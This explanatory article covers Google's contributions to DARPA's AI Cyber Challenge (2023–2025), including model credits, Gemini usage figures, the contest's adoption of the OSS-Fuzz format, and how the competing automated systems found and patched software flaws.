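# Google's support for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)

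## The competition and what Google promised

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest for computer programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, opened it in August 2023 and announced the winners in August 2025. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, worked with DARPA on the contest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part as "collaborators", the contest's name for firms that supplied models, expertise or credits (prepaid allowances for a company's services). Google gave credits and access to its models and lent engineers. The organizers modelled the final on OSS-Fuzz, a free testing service for open-source projects that Google already ran.

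The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. DARPA (2023) said at the launch that it chose them because open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones to electrical grids, and volunteers often write it. In an earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, machines also found and patched flaws, but in simplified programs on a purpose-built operating system. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AIxCC that several competitors co-wrote, says AIxCC differed from that contest by targeting real software and including large language models among the tools.

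### One flaw, from crash to repair

A flaw that turned up in the 2024 semifinal shows what the programs had to do. SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside billions of devices and applications. One of its text-search features takes options in pairs, a name followed by a value, as in `case_sensitive 1`. The code goes through the list two items at a time, treats the first as the name and the second as the value, and never checks that the second exists. If a user types the name alone, SQLite reads one place past the end of the list. It expects the address of some text there, gets a zero, follows it and crashes. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* gives a single line that triggers the crash:

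`CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');`

In the contest's terms, this line is a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows a flaw is real by making the program fail. Team Atlanta's entry, Atlantis, found the flaw and then wrote a patch that checks for another item before reading it and returns an error if there is none. Building the software, writing the patch and checking it took about 15 minutes. SQLite's maintainers adopted a simpler fix, a test at the top of the function that rejects any list with an odd number of items.

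Stopping a crash is easier than repairing its cause. A member of Team Atlanta gave two general-purpose models the same bug and a plain request for a patch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patch stopped the crash but still let the program read past the end of the list. GPT-4o's patch added the missing check for only one of the two affected options.

Each team entered a program like Atlantis, called a cyber reasoning system (CRS). To find inputs like the line above, most of these systems rely on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds the inputs into one part of a larger program. For SQLite, a harness could pass each input to the database as a command. A sanitizer also helps, because it is a checker built into a test version of the program that reports errors such as reading past the end of a buffer.

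Sanitizers matter because many memory errors cause no visible trouble at the moment they happen. For the 2025 final the organizers planted one in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. As curl's lead developer explains in daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the added code copied a header from a web server's reply into a buffer of 64 bytes, so that any longer header spilled into the memory next door. Without a sanitizer the program might well carry on as if nothing had happened. (He found the flaws planted in curl rather easy, and suggested harder ones for any future contest.)

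The organizers had inserted the curl flaw as a synthetic vulnerability, while the SQLite flaw was real. Team Atlanta earned no points for finding a real flaw in the semifinal, but the rules of the final allowed points for real flaws too.

Requiring a crashing input gives firmer proof of a flaw than asking a language model to read the code and give an opinion. *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) and the Needle Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (Pearce, Landers and Wheeler, 2024) tested the second approach by showing ten models a Linux function with a known flaw and asking each about 73 times whether it was vulnerable. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes every time, Google's older codechat-bison never did, and most of the others gave inconsistent answers. Gemini's perfect score proves little, because the experiment included no sound function and a model that calls everything vulnerable would have done just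 as well.

### How the final worked

In the final, each system received challenge projects, which were real open-source programs, usually with planted flaws. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, describes two main kinds of task. A "full" task covered an entire code base and lasted 12 hours in the scored round. A "delta" task covered only the flaws that a particular change had introduced, and lasted six hours. The systems could use the internet only for approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build their software, so the AI companies' services were a basic part of the contest.

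A system could earn up to two points for a proof of vulnerability and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. It could earn up to one point for correctly judging whether a warning from another analysis tool was genuine. Grouping findings that belonged to the same flaw could earn it up to seven points, but it could lose as many if the grouping was wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers set these weights by how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. Late submissions could earn as little as half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

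The semifinal counted a patch only if the same system had also proved the flaw, which hurt systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. The final dropped that rule and tested patches against every team's proofs. It also replaced the semifinal's project-by-project setup with the OSS-Fuzz format.

### Timeline and prizes

DARPA launched the contest on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. It planned a qualifying event in spring 2024, followed by a semifinal for up to 20 teams and a final for up to five, both at DEF CON, a hacking conference held in the same city each August. In March 2024, DARPA chose seven small businesses to receive up to $1 million each through a funded track, and it kept registration open to everyone else until 30 April (DARPA, 2024).

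At the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on the same five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants. Seven teams advanced to the final instead of the planned five, and each received $2 million. Four of the seven came from the small-business track.

The final had four rounds in 2025. Three exhibition rounds, on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June, let teams and organizers find problems before the scored round. That round began on 26 June and ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta won $4 million, the New York security company Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team from the US and South Korea, won $1.5 million.

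Published totals for the prize money differ, mostly because they include different things. At the launch, MeriTalk reported $18.5 million, "fully funded by DARPA". That fits five finalists at $2 million each plus $8.5 million for the final. The later official total of $29.5 million includes two more finalists and the $7 million for small businesses. On results day, DARPA and ARPA-H added another $1.4 million for teams that build their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. Google's contribution was separate from the prizes.

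### The pledge of August 2023

The launch announcements describe Google's commitments in a few sentences, most of which cover all four companies together. The White House wrote that the companies were "lending their expertise and making their cutting-edge technology available for this challenge", and that competitors could use the technology to design new security tools. DARPA said the companies would work with it "to make their cutting-edge technology and expertise available to challenge competitors".

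Google's statement on the AIxCC website is from Royal Hansen, its vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering. It appears on the *Google* page, which is undated but was online by May 2024. Hansen said Google had used AI against network attackers and Gmail spam, and was joining DARPA and its industry peers "in support of further research on this incredibly important topic".

These texts contain no figures for the companies' contributions. The White House announced almost $20 million in prizes and $7 million for small businesses, all of it public money. DARPA's launch text gives only the numbers of teams and the 80% estimate, and Hansen's statement has no figures. Two news articles also give no amount for the companies. Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023) reports that Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, told reporters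 the companies would provide their platforms and expertise. Axios' *U.S. taps cyber pros to develop AI cybersecurity tools* reports that the companies would make their models available.

Nobody named a model, set a date for competitors' access, or said that access would be free. A company could have kept the literal terms of this promise by selling competitors its ordinary products and sending an engineer to a few meetings. It is hard to see how a company could have broken it except by withdrawing. Any serious test of whether Google kept its word has to use its later commitments.

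### What Google undertook later

The specific undertakings came over the following year and a half:

- By May 2024 Google was offering each qualifying team $5,000 in credits for Google Cloud, its computing service, with AI models available through the same accounts.
- In June 2024 Google (2024) wrote that it would integrate advances into OSS-Fuzz as they emerged, so that the contest's outcomes would "directly improve security for the open source ecosystem".
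- A week before the August 2024 semifinal, in Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the company promised that its security experts would be available throughout the contest to advise on projects and infrastructure.
- The same experts would help develop the baseline for evaluating participants.
- Google also announced demonstrations of its AI technology at DEF CON, with staff on hand for technical discussions.
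- In March 2025 DARPA (2025) reported $50,000 in Google credits for each of the seven finalists, or $350,000 in all.

For the last item, DARPA wrote that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI "have each donated" the money, and the sum does not appear in any earlier announcement. Google's largest stated contribution therefore became public only after the company had made it, so it cannot count as a promise kept. Some of the engineering help became public in the same way. By the time Google wrote about it in June 2024, its staff had already helped the organizers design the challenges and had built their own trial system to test the contest.

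The $5,000 credits, expert advice, help with a baseline and demonstrations were promises, because Google announced them before the event they were for. They were modest and fairly easy to keep. The OSS-Fuzz statement was more demanding because it depended on what the competitors would invent, had no deadline, and would require most of the work after the contest.

Google also pointed teams to its Google for Startups programme, which covers up to $350,000 in cloud costs for AI startups. The finalists' credits add up to the same amount by coincidence. The programme had its own conditions, and a university team might not have qualified.

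### The other collaborators

Google's credits were the same size as its competitors'. AIxCC's *Anthropic* page listed $5,000 in credits for the Claude models, and OpenAI gave the same amount for its own. AIxCC's *Microsoft* page also listed $5,000 per team, plus up to $150,000 in credits for eligible startups on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft AI Powering DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Chappell, 2024) adds that teams could build their whole system on Azure and use the language models there. For the final, Microsoft was listed as providing expertise. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as making the $350,000 donations.

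The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation, signed on as "challenge advisor" to guide teams towards problems that matter to open-source projects, according to Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023). OpenSSF later brought in two specialists in attacking AI systems and promised to publish supporting material, give competitors feedback and make sure the scoring underwent adversarial testing.

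| Collaborator | Credits per team, semifinal | Credits per finalist, final | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $5,000 | $50,000 | Security experts, help with contest design, OSS-Fuzz |
| Anthropic | $5,000 | $50,000 | Technical support |
| OpenAI | $5,000 | $50,000 | Technical support |
| Microsoft | $5,000 | None listed | Expertise, startup credits, OpenAI models through Azure |
| OpenSSF | None | None | Advice to teams and organizers, testing of the scoring |

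By these figures, Google supplied a quarter of the companies' standard credits for the semifinal and a third of the donated model credits for the final. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the same amount as Google both times. Google was the only one of the companies that ran the testing service whose format the final adopted.

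## Cloud credits and access to Gemini

Google gave its credits in two batches, a small one for the 2024 semifinal and a larger one for the 2025 final. For the semifinal, it offered each qualifying team $5,000 in credits, up to a total of $1 million. About 40 teams took part, so it gave out at most about $200,000.

A team could use the credits for any eligible Google Cloud service, including Gemini, Google's family of language models. In the semifinal, each system had four hours and $100 of model use per challenge, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) and Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). The $5,000 in credits would have paid for 50 practice runs at that budget if the team used only Gemini. This was useful to an entrant like Theori, which put two employees on the project and wrote its system between May and July 2024.

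The credits were for preparation only. When DARPA opened its test setup on 30 May 2024, teams had to use their own keys (passwords that give a program access to a paid model). From 21 June, and again in the semifinal, the setup used the organizers' keys instead.

### How a request reached Gemini

The systems had no internet access during the semifinal. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) allowed them only one outside connection, through LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to different companies' language models.

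Competing systems reached Gemini through the organizers' copy of LiteLLM. For example, to have Gemini analyze a suspicious function in the Nginx web server, one of the semifinal's projects, a system sent LiteLLM a request that named Gemini as the model. The request used the format of OpenAI's interface, which DARPA required for every model. LiteLLM checked that the system was within its limits for that model, forwarded the request to Google under the organizers' key, and returned the answer. LiteLLM also connected to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's Azure, which hosted some of OpenAI's models, so a team could switch from Gemini to Claude by changing little more than the model's name.

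DARPA also banned any model that a team had trained or tuned itself. One aim of the semifinal was to find out what the collaborators' general-purpose models could do, and DARPA wanted every team to have the same resources. As a result, about 40 teams had to choose among models from three companies, including Google.

DARPA had promised the list of approved models by 1 May 2024. A later version of the list appears in the DARPA instructions that Theori published with its semifinal code. That version must date from after 20 June, because it includes a Claude model labelled with that date. It lists three Google models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, a May preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a model that turns text into numbers for searching. Each system could send either Gemini model 120 requests a minute, compared with 400 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for each Claude model. Google's limit on tokens, the word fragments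 that companies use to measure and bill model use, was still "pending".

The lower request limit probably didn't matter much. At 120 requests a minute, a system could send 28,800 in four hours, but $100 would cover that many only if each cost no more than about a third of a cent. Most systems would have run out of money first, although one that sent requests in bursts could still have hit the limit.

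Theori also pointed out that the contest didn't offer the Gemini model that could take in two million tokens at once. The Gemini 1.5 Pro on the contest's list must have been a version with a smaller limit.

Going by Theori's reasoning, the teams lost little. Theori estimated that feeding the whole Linux kernel through the cheapest available model, Claude 3 Haiku at 25 cents per million tokens, would cost around $130, more than the limit for a challenge. That price implies about 520 million tokens, so a model with room for two million could have held less than half a percent of the kernel at a time. Theori added that models tend to get worse as their input fills up. A smaller project might have fitted in whole, but even at Haiku's price, a query that filled the two-million-token window would have cost 50 cents, and 200 of them would have used up the budget.

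The semifinal involved little spending on AI models. Each team could spend at most $100 on each of five projects, or $500 in total. The limit for all 40 teams was about $20,000 across all the companies' models. Google's credits for preparation were worth up to ten times as much.

### The final's two sums of $50,000

Google gave each finalist $50,000 in credits, which DARPA described as being for language models "to support CRS development". The semifinal credits had been for cloud services in general. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same amount as Google, so each team had $150,000 to experiment with. Kim and colleagues, of Team Atlanta, write that a team could spend more if it paid the difference itself. The organizers added $100,000 per team for development on Azure.

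It is easy to confuse this $50,000 with another one. In the scored round each system had a budget of $50,000 for models from all companies together, and a further $85,000 for computing on Azure. Each of the final's four rounds had its own budgets:

| Round | Models, per team | Azure computing, per team |
|---|---|---|
| First exhibition round | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Second exhibition round | $10,000 | $20,000 |
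| Third exhibition round | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Scored round | $50,000 | $85,000 |

The scored round had 53 challenge projects, so the model budget came to about $940 for each, more than nine times the semifinal's $100.

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organizers supplied the keys and counted model use at each company's public list price. If a system overspent either budget, its later submissions didn't count. DARPA also lifted the ban on custom models if teams ran them on Azure and released them as open source. Zhang and colleagues found that only two teams had tuned open models and only one used the result in the contest, because prompting the best commercial models was cheaper and more predictable.

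It is unclear whose credits paid for the model use in these rounds. DARPA wrote in the guide that the organizers supplied and paid for the Azure subscriptions, but for the models it mentioned only that they supplied the keys. It also thanked the collaborators for "generously providing their resources", which could refer to the rounds or just to development. Neither Google nor the teams clarified this in their own accounts. For the scored round, the answer would barely change an estimate of Google's contribution, because the systems used only about $4,600 worth of Gemini.

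The systems could have used Google's models in the final even if Google had not been a collaborator. Team Atlanta set aside $75 for Grok, a model from xAI, and spent some of it, although xAI was not a collaborator. The organizers could evidently approve a company's models without a donation from it. Google's support added free use of its models during development.

### How much Google gave in total

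According to figures from DARPA and Google, Google's credits for the two stages were worth at most about $550,000 at list price. Google's cost was probably lower, and any credits that teams left unused cost it almost nothing.

Axios reported that each company contributed over $1 million, which DARPA's figures do not support. Even if Google had also covered the full model budget of all seven teams in the three exhibition rounds, another $350,000, its total would have been only about $900,000. The three companies' donations for the final add up to $1.05 million, so the most likely explanation is that Axios mistook the combined total for each company's share.

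CyberScoop included Microsoft among the companies that gave $350,000. DARPA left Microsoft off its list of those donors in both March and August 2025. DARPA ran the contest and its account stayed the same, so it is the more reliable source.

### Gemini's share of the scored round

The most detailed figures on what the systems used come from the study by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. They had the organizers' database and the code of all seven systems, and they talked to the organizers and every team.

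The 21 authors also had ties to the contest. About ten belonged to Team Atlanta, five more belonged to two other finalists, and the remaining six worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest with DARPA. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta funded the research. Three authors also list an affiliation with Microsoft, a Google competitor. These ties are a reason for care with their judgements of the teams, but less of a concern for a table of bills. Trail of Bits (2025), which had no one among the authors, had already published the same $29,400 figure for Team Atlanta's model spending.

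Added up by company, the spending in the scored round looks like this:

| Company | Model spending | Share | Teams with recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $54,800 | 69% | 7 |
| OpenAI | $19,700 | 25% | 7 |
| Google | $4,600 | 6% | 4 |
| xAI | Under $100 | Under 1% | 1 |
| All companies | $78,800 | 100% | 7 |

(The rows come to slightly more than the total because Zhang and colleagues rounded each team's figures.)

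Team Atlanta spent about $2,800 on Gemini and the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain spent about $1,600, which together made up nearly all of the seven teams' recorded Gemini spending. Theori spent $200 and Lacrosse spent less than $100. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug have no recorded Gemini spending.

A team with no entry for Gemini may still have used it, because DARPA worked out model use from records that the teams' systems sent in, and Zhang and colleagues found that teams were selective about what they uploaded. The doubt is greatest for 42-b3yond-6ug, whose patching component could use Gemini among other models. But that team spent only $1,100 on models in total, so any unrecorded Gemini spending is likely to be small.

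DARPA's own total for model spending is slightly higher, at $82,000. The figure comes from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the contest's programme manager, showed on results day. The reason for the difference is unclear, but Gemini's share is about 6% of either total.

Carney also listed the three models that each team used most, and none of them was a Gemini model. OpenAI's models took 13 of the 21 places and Anthropic's took the other eight. The ranking probably counts requests rather than dollars, since Team Atlanta's three models are all from OpenAI while two-thirds of its money went to Anthropic. Low prices alone therefore can't explain the low spending on Gemini, because if teams had sent it huge numbers of cheap requests, it should have appeared on the list.

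### Why the systems used so little Gemini

Lack of access is the easiest explanation to rule out for why teams spent less on Gemini than on Anthropic's models, at least in the final. Kim and colleagues found that Google's standard limits of 2,000 requests and eight million tokens a minute were sufficient for Team Atlanta. Anthropic's standard limits were too low, and the organizers had to negotiate a more than fourfold increase, yet Anthropic's models still accounted for most of the spending. Connecting a system to Gemini was not hard either, since five of the seven finalists used LiteLLM, which lets the same code call different companies' models.

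Cost does not explain much either. No team used up its model budget, and even Team Atlanta, the biggest spender, stopped at 59% of it. All the companies' models drew on the same $50,000, so a team that preferred Claude to Gemini could simply pay for Claude. (During development it was different, because Google's credits were no good for anyone else's models.)

Before the scored round, Team Atlanta planned how to divide its $50,000 among the parts of its system and the companies whose models it used. It set aside $7,940, or 16%, for Gemini. For the parts that looked for flaws in C and in Java, it allotted as much to Gemini as to Anthropic's models, $2,784 each. Gemini also got half of the $500 budget for judging other tools' warnings. For patching, the team allotted six times as much to Anthropic as to Google. It evidently thought Gemini good enough for finding flaws but relied mainly on Claude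 to repair them.

The system then spent far less on Gemini than the team had planned, but the same happened with OpenAI:

| Company | Team Atlanta's plan | Actual spending | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $21,933 | $20,000 | 91% |
| OpenAI | $20,052 | $6,600 | 33% |
| Google | $7,940 | $2,800 | 35% |

This team accounts for most of the Gemini spending. Its spending on Claude stayed close to the plan, while its spending on everything else dropped by about two-thirds, so the shortfall was not specific to Gemini. Kim and colleagues do not explain the gap.

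There is little evidence that the other teams thought Gemini was worse, though that would fit the numbers. In October 2024, *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* tested several models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the contest's modified version of Nginx, and OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest success rate. The result may have influenced teams that were choosing models at the time, but by the scored round they were using newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. It can't show how Gemini compared with its rivals in summer 2025.

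The design of the systems probably affected how much each team spent on Gemini. The two teams that spent substantial amounts on it both valued variety. Team Atlanta ran many different methods side by side, and Fuzzing Brain had 23 strategies and wanted to use models in as diverse a way as possible. A third company's models are useful to teams like these even if they aren't the best, because they may catch something the others miss. Trail of Bits broke the work into small, well-defined steps that mid-priced models could handle, and it spent nearly all its model money with Anthropic.

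Theori may have had a more technical reason for directing 71% of its model spending to OpenAI. Its system used the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers as a cheap measure of confidence. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's instructions for this technique, so Theori may have relied on OpenAI for it.

Habit is also a plausible explanation for teams' choice of models, but Shellphish's spending doesn't fit it well. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* reports that the university's security lab, which worked on Shellphish's system, used more than ten billion OpenAI tokens in the two years of the contest. In the scored round, however, Shellphish spent $2,600 with Anthropic and $400 with OpenAI.

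A team's bills in the scored round may not reflect its development work, as Shellphish's case shows. The companies and the teams have not published how much of Google's $350,000 the finalists used while building their systems, or what they used it for. That sum is about 76 times the Gemini spending in the scored round. If the teams used even a tenth of it, they used Gemini far more during development than their systems did in the round that decided the prizes.

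## Engineering help and the OSS-Fuzz platform

The AIxCC final adopted the format of OSS-Fuzz. According to Google (2018), OSS-Fuzz started in December 2016 and runs on Google's cloud. By June 2024, it had helped developers find and fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,200 projects.

### How OSS-Fuzz works

To join OSS-Fuzz, a project supplies harnesses and a build recipe, which consists mainly of a Dockerfile and a script named `build.sh`. For astroid, the library underlying the Python code checker Pylint, these files download the code, set up the other software it needs, compile the harnesses and pack up any sample inputs, according to Pylint's *OSS-Fuzz integration*.

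Google's *Architecture* describes the rest of the process. OSS-Fuzz builds the project from the recipe with sanitizers and runs the harnesses on a stream of generated inputs. If an input makes the program fail, OSS-Fuzz files a report and alerts the developers. After they change the code, OSS-Fuzz checks that the fix works and closes the report. The report becomes public when it is closed, or after 90 days if the developers have not fixed the flaw.

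The fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and alter those further. This makes the starting inputs, or seeds, very important. A fuzzer that starts from a valid PDF file can reach code deep inside a PDF reader by making small changes, while one that starts from random bytes may never get past the reader's first check. Google's *FAQ* lists poor seeds and slow execution among the reasons a fuzzer may run for days and find nothing.

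During the contest, OSS-Fuzz found bugs but left all repairs to the developers, so it covered only half of what AIxCC asked for. Google began attaching AI-written patches to some bug reports in July 2026, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

### Google's trial run on the Linux kernel

In June 2024, about two months before the semifinal, Google wrote that its OSS-Fuzz and security engineering teams had helped design the challenges and the contest's framework. The teams had also built a cyber reasoning system and tried it on the organizers' sample challenge, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The system relied mostly on non-AI methods, and Google published the system's weak points to show competitors where a language model might help.

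Ordinary C and Java programs were straightforward because the contest's harnesses took input the same way as those on OSS-Fuzz. The kernel took more work. Google's engineers considered Syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer, but it tests the whole kernel, while the contest's harness exercised only specific parts. They chose AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary programs, and adapted the kernel to it.

To do this, they built a version of the kernel that included a sanitizer and recorded which code each input reached. They ran it in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. For every input, a small program wrapped around the contest's harness passed the input to the harness, gave AFL the record of the code reached, and searched the kernel's log for a sanitizer report.

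The sample harness also had a defect that left files open, so it would soon have hit the system's limit on open files and made the fuzzing useless. The engineers worked around this by closing the leftover files after each run. Google didn't say whether the organizers later fixed the harness.

AFL could now fuzz the kernel, but even after hours it did not easily find the flaw unless the engineers gave it seeds close to an input that would trigger it. The harness expected input in a complicated format, and each attempt was slow. Google suggested asking a language model to read the harness's source code, work out the format, and write the seeds or a script to generate them. It cited experiments by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University as a sign that this could work.

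The semifinal's rules also required a system to name the commit, or recorded change to the code, that introduced the flaw. This was fairly mechanical with an input that caused a crash, because Google's system could search the project's history for the first version that crashed.

It "patched" the bug by undoing that commit. Since a commit may also contain changes that the program needs, the system tried undoing different parts of it until the crash disappeared and the program still passed its tests. However, if a commit adds support for a new kind of message without checking the message's length, undoing the whole commit stops the crash but also removes the new feature, and undoing only parts of it can't add the missing check. Google called the method "rather brute force" and expected it to fail when a repair needed subtle changes.

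Google also recommended using language models to write patches. A team could keep the request short by showing a model only the functions named in the crash report, then test each proposed patch against the crashing input and the program's own tests. Alternatively, a model could work as an agent that compiles its patch, checks for failures and tries again. Google also thought models could help separate real flaws from false alarms in static analysis, which examines code without running it.

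Many of the finalists' systems ended up working along these lines. Zhang and colleagues found that six of the seven used language models to produce seeds, all by having the models write Python scripts. All seven reran crashing inputs to test their patches. It is hard to credit Google's advice for this, because the idea about seeds was already in circulation and rerunning the crash is the obvious way to check a repair.

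There is better evidence that Google had identified a real obstacle in the kernel. Only one team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found a flaw in the semifinal's kernel challenge, according to *Two-year Recap*, a memoir by lkmidas, one of the team's core members. The input formats of kernel harnesses had held up Google's fuzzer, and lkmidas's job was to work them out with static analysis instead. The team's fuzzers included Syzkaller, which Google had ruled out, though lkmidas does not say which fuzzer found the flaw.

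The organizers then dropped the kernel from the final, so the most laborious part of Google's trial applied to only one of the semifinal's five projects and to none of the final's.

### How the contest came to use OSS-Fuzz

DARPA used OSS-Fuzz's design "as a reference" when it laid out the semifinal's challenge projects. Each project had a Dockerfile and a `build.sh`, as on OSS-Fuzz, along with a script to build, patch and test it through a standard set of commands. But DARPA had modified the process and warned teams not to assume everything would match OSS-Fuzz.

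Zhang and colleagues count the large amount of engineering needed to adapt to each project separately as one of the semifinal's two design flaws. lkmidas reports that 42-b3yond-6ug's system did nothing on one or two of the five projects. The team found build errors in the logs that it had never seen in testing, and these had stopped the system before it could search for vulnerabilities.

The AIxCC final used OSS-Fuzz itself. For each task, each competing system received one archive with the project's code and another with the OSS-Fuzz tools for building and running it. DARPA supplied harnesses for C and Java in the style of libFuzzer, OSS-Fuzz's default fuzzer.

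All 24 repositories behind the scored challenges were on OSS-Fuzz, 14 of them in C and 10 in Java, with 301 harnesses in total. The organizers chose software that mattered to infrastructure or health care, and added the projects that were not already on OSS-Fuzz. Five further challenge projects had no harnesses and did not count towards the score.

The common format gave teams plenty of practice material. 42-b3yond-6ug collected more than 200 publicly known bugs from over 80 projects that worked with OSS-Fuzz. About 80 bugs in 40 projects were usable, since some projects would not build in the contest's setup and others were written in C++. Five teams also gathered seeds before the final from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub.

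The organizers used a customized version of OSS-Fuzz's base images, the standard software environments in which projects are built. lkmidas writes that changes to these images, the rules or the contest's interfaces would break something in the team's system, which would then take a day or two to fix.

The final took its format and many of its tools from Google's OSS-Fuzz platform, but the systems did their fuzzing on Microsoft's cloud.

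### How far ordinary fuzzing could get

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the final's flaws fuzzing alone could have found. They ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel on each harness known to lead to a flaw, using the final's OSS-Fuzz settings and no language model. Each harness got 16 cores for up to six hours. They repeated this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it.

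The contest had 63 known flaws, nearly all of them planted:

| Language | Known flaws | Fuzzing alone found | Only the teams' systems found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found just over half of the flaws, including 75% of those in C but only 17% of those in Java. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Java programs often expect highly structured input such as XML. Many of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. OSS-Fuzz's default seeds were also worse for Java.

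The figure for C probably overstates how effective fuzzing is. Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, and the organizers deliberately made most of those 21 easy to find to test how well systems repaired flaws and recognized duplicates.

Six of the seven teams' systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Language models probably explain most of the difference, since they were the most common addition to ordinary fuzzing. Of the 22 extra flaws, 15 were in delta tasks, where a system could read the change that introduced the flaw and write an input to target it. Some of the 22 could be reached only through compressed or URL-encoded input. Random changes to a compressed file usually make it invalid, but a model can write a script that builds the harmful content and then compresses it.

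The experiment ran the fuzzer from Team Atlanta's system under ideal conditions, on harnesses that the researchers already knew led to flaws. It may therefore overstate what the fuzzer would have found in the contest, where a system had to divide its computers among many harnesses without knowing which ones led to flaws. But a longer run, another fuzzer or better seeds might have found more.

Even so, fuzzing was central to the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably combined this kind of fuzzing with basic AI patching would have finished in the top three. Several finalists missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find, often because their systems broke down.

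### Where the format strained

Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, caused the worst trouble. It has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses, each about 20.9 GB once compiled, so one build needed roughly 1 TB of disk space. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a Wireshark task triggered the failures that, partway through the final, stopped Trail of Bits and Theori from scoring, but the teams' records are too incomplete to prove it.

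Even a system that completed the build could run out of time. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and building Wireshark used most of that. For one flaw, this left too little time for a patching method that later succeeded in the laboratory.

Smaller differences between projects caused problems too. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, included its own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer, which replaced the one the teams' systems had installed. A flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that tried it only once discarded a valid proof.

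These differences remained despite the shared format because each project still had its own code and build process. But the format let teams encounter many of the differences in public projects before the final, as 42-b3yond-6ug did.

### What Google did specially for the contest

OSS-Fuzz was open source and predated AIxCC by almost seven years. The organizers could have copied its format, and the teams could have used its tools, even if Google had never joined as a collaborator. OSS-Fuzz was very valuable to the contest, but most of that value came from work Google had done for other reasons.

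Google's special contribution was the time its engineers spent helping with the design, the trial system and the published advice. The amount of time is unknown, as is its effect on the decision to adopt OSS-Fuzz for the final. Zhang and colleagues attribute that decision to the engineering burden of the semifinal, which the organizers could have seen without Google's help. But Google's engineers knew the platform best, so their advice may have made the change easier.

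Google later promised expert advice, but there is little public record of which teams received it or what they learned from it. In July 2024, DARPA (2024) wrote that Google and the other three companies were "providing their subject matter expertise", but did not describe what each did.

The promised help with a "baseline for evaluating participants" is also unclear. Google had described its kernel system as a baseline, so it may have meant something similar. But Zhang and colleagues recommend that organizers of future contests build a baseline system and run it alongside the teams' systems, which suggests that the final did not have one. Their own fuzzing experiment served a similar purpose after the event.

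### Google at DEF CON

Google's public role began two days after the launch. On 11 August 2023, Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, and Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's security chief, joined a 20-minute panel about the contest. DEF CON's *DARPA Announces an AI Cyber Initiative* also lists speakers from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and OpenSSF.

Trail of Bits (2024) reports that Adkins spoke on the AIxCC stage at the 2024 semifinal and that 12,500 people visited the contest's area. The demonstrations Google had planned for the event could explain AI security to the public and advertise Google's security products, but they came too late to help teams prepare.

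For the 2025 final, DARPA scheduled a talk by Adkins, "The Path Towards Self-Defending Systems". Speakers from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were also on the programme. A few weeks earlier, *A summer of security*, by Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2025), had called AIxCC "our two-year AI Cyber Challenge" with DARPA. This wording makes Google sound more like a joint organizer than one of four collaborators.

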